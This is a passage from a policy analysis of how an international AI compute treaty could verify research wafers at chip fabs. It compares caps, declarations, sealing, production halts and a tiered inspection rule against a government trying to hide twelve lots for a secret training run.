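The argument from memory and packaging is strong as long as both remain scarce and outside a cheater's control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, but warns that this would change if the supply chain spread beyond a few companies.

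In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. By October, CXMT was reportedly planning to start production even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

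Low yields make memory harder to count. Suppose CXMT attempted a million stacks a year (an invented figure) and the reported yields applied to finished stacks. It would have 200,000 good stacks at a 20 percent yield and 300,000 at 30 percent. Inspectors who knew only that the yield was between 20 and 30 percent would be unsure about 100,000 stacks, more than the twelve lots need.

Like Intel's Crescent Island, Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU does without this memory. It uses 500 megabytes of memory built into the chip instead, and TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) calls it "HBM-free". Nvidia sells it for running trained models, not for training them, but the draft agreement covers chips for both uses.

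It is also hard to say what counts as research. TrendForce's *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers* (2026) reports that Groq, the start-up behind that chip's design, was raising its order at Samsung from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000, and that the previous year's output had mostly been sample chips for evaluation. Chen's *Groq reportedly urges Samsung to expand wafer production* gives the same account, but both articles rely on the South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. There is no sign that Groq misdescribed its order, but an exemption for samples could have covered thirty times as many wafers as the twelve lots contain.

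The most serious problem with an exemption is that a government could store exempt wafers uncut for years, leave the treaty, and only then package them, when inspectors could no longer count memory stacks or visit packaging plants. Three hundred wafers fit in twelve pods. Checks on packaging can catch a cheat who wants to use the chips in secret, but they cannot stop one from stockpiling wafers.

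### Capping the number of wafers

A cap would be simple to enforce. Inspectors would count research wafer starts and compare the total with a fixed number, without having to judge whether any experiment was genuine. The cap would also stop a fab from relabelling half of its production as research.

However, a cap high enough for the fab's real research would also leave room for the twelve lots.

| What the cap covers | Wafers a year at the fab's current level | Multiple of the 300 hidden wafers | Accelerators if every wafer carried them |
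|---|---|---|---|
| All research wafers | 24,000 | 80 | 960,000 |
| Full-flow research wafers | 8,000 | 27 | 320,000 |
| Research wafers with accelerator masks | 2,000 | 7 | 80,000 |

A cap alone would keep out the twelve lots only if it were below 300 wafers a year. That would end almost 99 percent of the fab's research, and a cheat could still collect 300 wafers over two years.

If the cap were set at one of the higher levels, a government that wanted a secret training run could stay under it by giving up some legitimate experiments. Under the first cap in the table, it would give up 1.25 percent of the fab's research wafers, a small loss. Even under the third, it would give up only 15 percent of the accelerator lots.

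Narrowing the cap therefore helps, but enforcing the narrower versions requires inspectors who can tell which wafers are full-flow and which masks they used. This removes the cap's main advantage of avoiding wafer inspections.

### Capping accelerators

A cap could count accelerator dies instead of wafers. This would track the danger better, since a wafer of university test chips would no longer count the same as a wafer of H100s. But the 80 lots could yield 80,000 usable accelerators a year, so an annual cap high enough to allow them all would still be nearly seven times the number the cheat needs.

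Most research dies do not last long, so a cap on how many exist at one time could be lower. If the average die lasted four months before engineers destroyed it, about 27,000 would exist at once, which is still more than twice the 11,700 needed for the training run.

The cap becomes useful when it applies only to accelerators that inspectors are not supervising. It could then be as low as the draft agreement's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, which is less than half a wafer's worth. Engineers could make as many test accelerators as they needed, provided they kept them where inspectors could account for them.

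The cap should count H100-equivalents rather than dies, because dies differ in computing power. A thousand dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, supply only about 405 H100-equivalents before packaging losses. The cap should also cover every die on a wafer, whether or not the die has passed a test. Otherwise, a fab could keep its best dies out of the count by not testing them.

New kinds of chip could make any such definition out of date. Scher and colleagues concede that the features they would use to recognise AI chips hold only "as a snapshot". Their definition of a cluster has a speed limit and a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. A rack of 256 Groq 3 LPUs has 128 gigabytes of memory on the chips and 12 terabytes of ordinary memory beside them. The rack has a tenth of the memory limit if only the on-chip memory counts, but more than nine times the limit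 if the ordinary memory counts too.

To avoid depending on features like these, a treaty could presume that any large die made on an advanced process is an accelerator until its designer shows otherwise, as the American foundry rule does for exports. It would also need a quick way to amend the definition. Under the draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body can make immediate thirty-day changes to the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research. This power does not cover the definition of an AI chip or the rules for monitoring fabs, and an annex should extend it to both.

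### Declaring every lot

Under a declaration rule, a fab would record research wafers in the same account as product wafers and state their purpose and design. It could run as many as it liked. A false entry would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model with the chips. They could check each entry against the masks, test results and packaging records.

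If nobody makes those comparisons, the twelve lots pass easily. The cheat declares them as yield experiments on an accelerator, and they look like the other 68, so all 80 entries seem truthful to inspectors and the total balances.

Checking the design is feasible. Scher notes that the few companies able to make the most advanced chips can see much of their customers' designs, and that inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. Governments that sign a treaty could override any contract that forbids such analysis.

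Checking the design does not reveal who will use the chips. CSIS describes how Chinese companies can use shell companies and other design firms to evade export rules, and SemiAnalysis alleges that Huawei obtained TSMC wafers through many established Chinese designers besides Sophgo. Inspectors therefore have to track the accelerators after they leave the fab, regardless of the declared customer.

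Engineers would object that declarations delay experiments. They often request lots at short notice, and Ziarnetzky and colleagues assume in their planning model that planners know a fab's engineering needs for certain only for the current period. If every lot needed approval two weeks in advance, a one-week short-loop experiment would take three weeks, and a three-month full-flow lot would take about 15 percent longer.

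The solution is to require notice but not permission. A fab would file the declaration before the first wafer started and go ahead without waiting for a reply. At Intel's D2 fab, setting up an experiment took between two days and a week anyway, and the plan already contained most of the information a declaration would need. If engineers changed the route later, they would file an amendment before running the new step.

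Shipping samples is a harder case because the draft agreement requires 14 days' notice for transfers. A standing approval for shipments between a fab and a declared test laboratory would avoid most of that delay, as long as both recorded each shipment.

### Destroying, sealing or registering research accelerators

A rule against accumulation, like the one for Iran's centrifuge research, would require engineers either to destroy each accelerator from a research lot, to keep it under the inspectors' seal, or to enter it in the register of AI chips and install it in a declared data centre.

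This rule puts fairly little burden on honest research. Engineers who want only electrical measurements can test the wafer and then grind it down without cutting it into chips. If the chips turn out well, the company can register and sell them. The rule also provides a workable way to decide whether test samples count towards an annual limit on chip production, which the draft leaves open. They would count if registered but not if destroyed.

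The draft requires governments to update their chip registers every 90 days. If research accelerators had the same deadline, a cheat could run all twelve lots together and have 12,000 accelerators for up to three months before any of them was overdue. Packaging and installation would take some of that time, but the rest might cover much of a 100-day training run. The dies should therefore go under seal as soon as the wafer leaves its last process step, with the electrical tests done in view of the inspectors' cameras.

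Sealed accelerators can accumulate too. If the model fab sealed 80,000 a year and destroyed none, it would have 240,000 after three years, and a government leaving the treaty could break the seals in a day. The rule therefore also needs a cap on the sealed stock.

### Halting lines that inspectors cannot track

The strictest option is the draft agreement's rule that a plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track them. The best argument for halting is that it is easy to verify that a plant is closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring, neither of which requires access to a cleanroom. If the model fab closed completely, it could not produce the twelve lots.

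A partial halt is much harder to verify. If a fab stops making accelerators but continues with phone chips, it looks the same from above and uses about as much electricity. A cheat could pass off the twelve lots as phone chips, so inspectors would still have to check the designs. Scher and colleagues say that even a ban on all new AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that fabs were making only other chips.

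How much research a halt would stop depends on how precisely inspectors can identify accelerator lots. In the model fab, halting only those lots would stop 2,000 research wafers a year, about 8 percent of the total. If inspectors could not tell these from other full-flow research wafers, they would have to stop all 8,000. Closing the fab completely would stop all 24,000 research wafers, along with ordinary production.

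Even the narrowest halt would seriously affect accelerator makers, which need full-flow test lots to bring a new accelerator to market and to investigate a sudden fall in yield. Supporters of the draft see part of this as a benefit, since Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips anyway. But a complete halt at a cleanroom like CEA-Leti's, which has lots for hundreds of products, would also stop much work that probably has nothing to do with AI.

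Koopmanschap and Barten judge only whether such measures are technically feasible and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Their conclusion that governments could halt production is therefore not evidence that governments would be willing to do so. Halting production is more credible as the penalty for refusing inspectors than as the normal rule for research.

### A tiered rule

How closely a wafer is checked can depend on what it could become. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related problem, verifying that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds no single technique sufficient and recommends the strongest checks for the most critical chips, with neutral third parties as verifiers.

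The table illustrates how the idea would apply to research wafers. It was made for this comparison and does not summarize any treaty draft. Its limits are only examples.

| Kind of run | Declaration | Limit | Check | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-loop wafers | Monthly list of serial numbers | None | Exposure counts, and pods opened at random | Reuse or scrap, with a new declaration before any missing step |
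| Full-flow test wafers without accelerators | Each lot and its design, before it starts | None | Every mask set once, and finished wafers from a fifth of the lots | Sale or scrap, with a final count |
| Engineering lots with accelerator masks | Each lot and its design, with a hash of the plan, before it starts | 3,000 H100-equivalents under seal in the whole country | Every lot, from start to end state | Sealed within a day of the last step, then destroyed or registered |
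| Shuttle designs | Every design, designer and number of copies | 13,000 mm² of unsupervised advanced silicon per designer | Dies counted after cutting | Free delivery below the limit, and the accelerator rule above it |
| Pilot lines | Full account for any line that can finish an advanced wafer | No accelerator wafers while inspectors lack access | Transfers compared at both ends, and checks at the exits | Same as for each kind of wafer above |

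The limit of 3,000 H100-equivalents is based on the assumption that four of the 80 accelerator lots each year are qualification lots, whose chips must be kept for endurance tests. If the 4,000 chips from those lots were kept for six months on average, about 2,000 would be under seal at once, somewhat below the limit. A government that seized 3,000 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about four days. But it would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶, and inspectors would know that it had broken the seals. A country with several fabs would need a higher limit or would have to destroy its chips sooner.

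The shuttle limit comes from the draft's cluster threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100 dies have a total area of about 13,000 square millimetres, so a designer with less silicon than that on a similar process is unlikely to reach the threshold. The limit applies to the designer's running total, which falls only when the chips are destroyed. The limit would need to be lower for denser processes.

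The limit is generous for a university. Sixty test chips of 2 square millimetres each total 120 square millimetres, less than 1 percent of the limit. The foundry could file the declaration, and the university would only have to identify the designer. A start-up could receive sixty small accelerators of 214 square millimetres each from one wafer, about 12,800 square millimetres in total, and remain just within the limit.

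Small companies could suffer more from delays than from paperwork. Tesla reportedly postponed a shuttle run at Samsung's foundry, which set back a 2-nanometre AI chip from DeepX, a South Korean start-up, by about six months, according to AllMind's summary of *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers*. A treaty inspection that stopped a whole shuttle could similarly delay dozens of customers. If inspectors have doubts about one design, they should let the wafers run and hold back only that design's dies after cutting.

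The workload seems manageable. To follow every accelerator lot, inspectors would take on about three new lots every two weeks. They would also examine finished wafers from 48 of the roughly 240 other full-flow lots each year, or about one lot a week. Several lots would be in progress at any time, so the fab would probably need resident inspectors. However, they would spend most of their time counting and would have little reason to see a recipe.

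### The twelve lots under the tiered rule

A cheat who truthfully declares the twelve lots as engineering lots with accelerator masks has about three months before the wafers finish. The first pod must then reach the sealed store within a day. If it doesn't, inspectors know that up to 1,000 accelerators are missing before anyone has had time to package them. Starting all twelve lots together doesn't help the cheat, because they would all be overdue on the same day.

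The cheat could instead declare the twelve lots as phone chips. If the lots use a declared accelerator mask set, the scanner's records show the mismatch. A secret mask set with copied barcodes would make the records look right, but each finished wafer would carry about sixty very large dies instead of hundreds of small ones. If the twelve lots are among 240 and inspectors examine 48 at random, they have a 94 percent chance of picking at least one of the twelve.

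Declaring the lots as short-loop wafers would hide them no better. Short-loop wafers skip some layers by design, so if 300 of them pass through every mask in an accelerator set, the exposure counts won't match the declaration. A secret mask set would defeat this check too, and inspectors would then depend on opening pods and on wafer serial numbers.

The cheat might also try to stay below the shuttle limit. At sixteen H100-equivalents per front company, the training run would need 731 companies. A shuttle's exposure field fits four small accelerator designs, so their designs would fill 183 shuttles, more than TSMC launches in a year. At the university price for a 7-nanometre shuttle, about €5 million per design, the total would be about €3.7 billion. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so price alone would not rule this out, though finding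 731 plausible companies would be harder.

A single lot disguised as phone chips with secret masks would have a much better chance of escaping the random examination, at four in five. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a violation many times harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. With one lot instead of twelve, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take only about twelve times as long, a little over three years. To meet their standard, the rule would have to keep the cheat below about 117 accelerators, or three wafers, though they add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

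A missed lot would become more dangerous as algorithms improve, and they may improve much faster than the threefold a year assumed earlier. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold, at which rate a result that takes 300 wafers today would take five in a year. The Technical Body would have to keep lowering the limits, and inspectors would have to examine a growing share of lots.

Some AI research would escape the treaty's controls even if inspectors caught every lot. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Clusters of that size are below the draft's limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Stricter rules for research wafers would do little to prevent this work, because plenty of suitable chips already exist.

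This rule is hardest to enforce against a government that controls the fab and everyone who could contradict its records. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's older lithography machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which Huawei would package. With memory from CXMT, every stage from mask to finished accelerator could take place in China. The mask shop, fab and packaging plant could then submit false figures that matched. Chinese inspectors would have similar doubts about American fabs.

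Twelve lots of Huawei's Ascend 910C would supply at most 2,900 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the training run needs. A government relying on this chip would therefore have to hide many more lots, giving inspectors more chances to find one. The gap will narrow as Chinese processes and chips improve.

Against such a government, inspectors can rely only on what they observe themselves. They would need their own cameras at the scanners and the grinding machine, their own seals, and the right to choose which pods to open. Even then, they could miss an undeclared scanner in a building they had never entered.

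The draft agreement may not guarantee this access. Its Executive Council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site). The Council's proactive decisions require consensus, and any member can veto a decision by the Technical Body. Under that wording, China or the United States might be able to block an inspection of its own fab. An annex should therefore make routine access a standing right that needs no vote, and automatically halt accelerator production when a fab refuses it.
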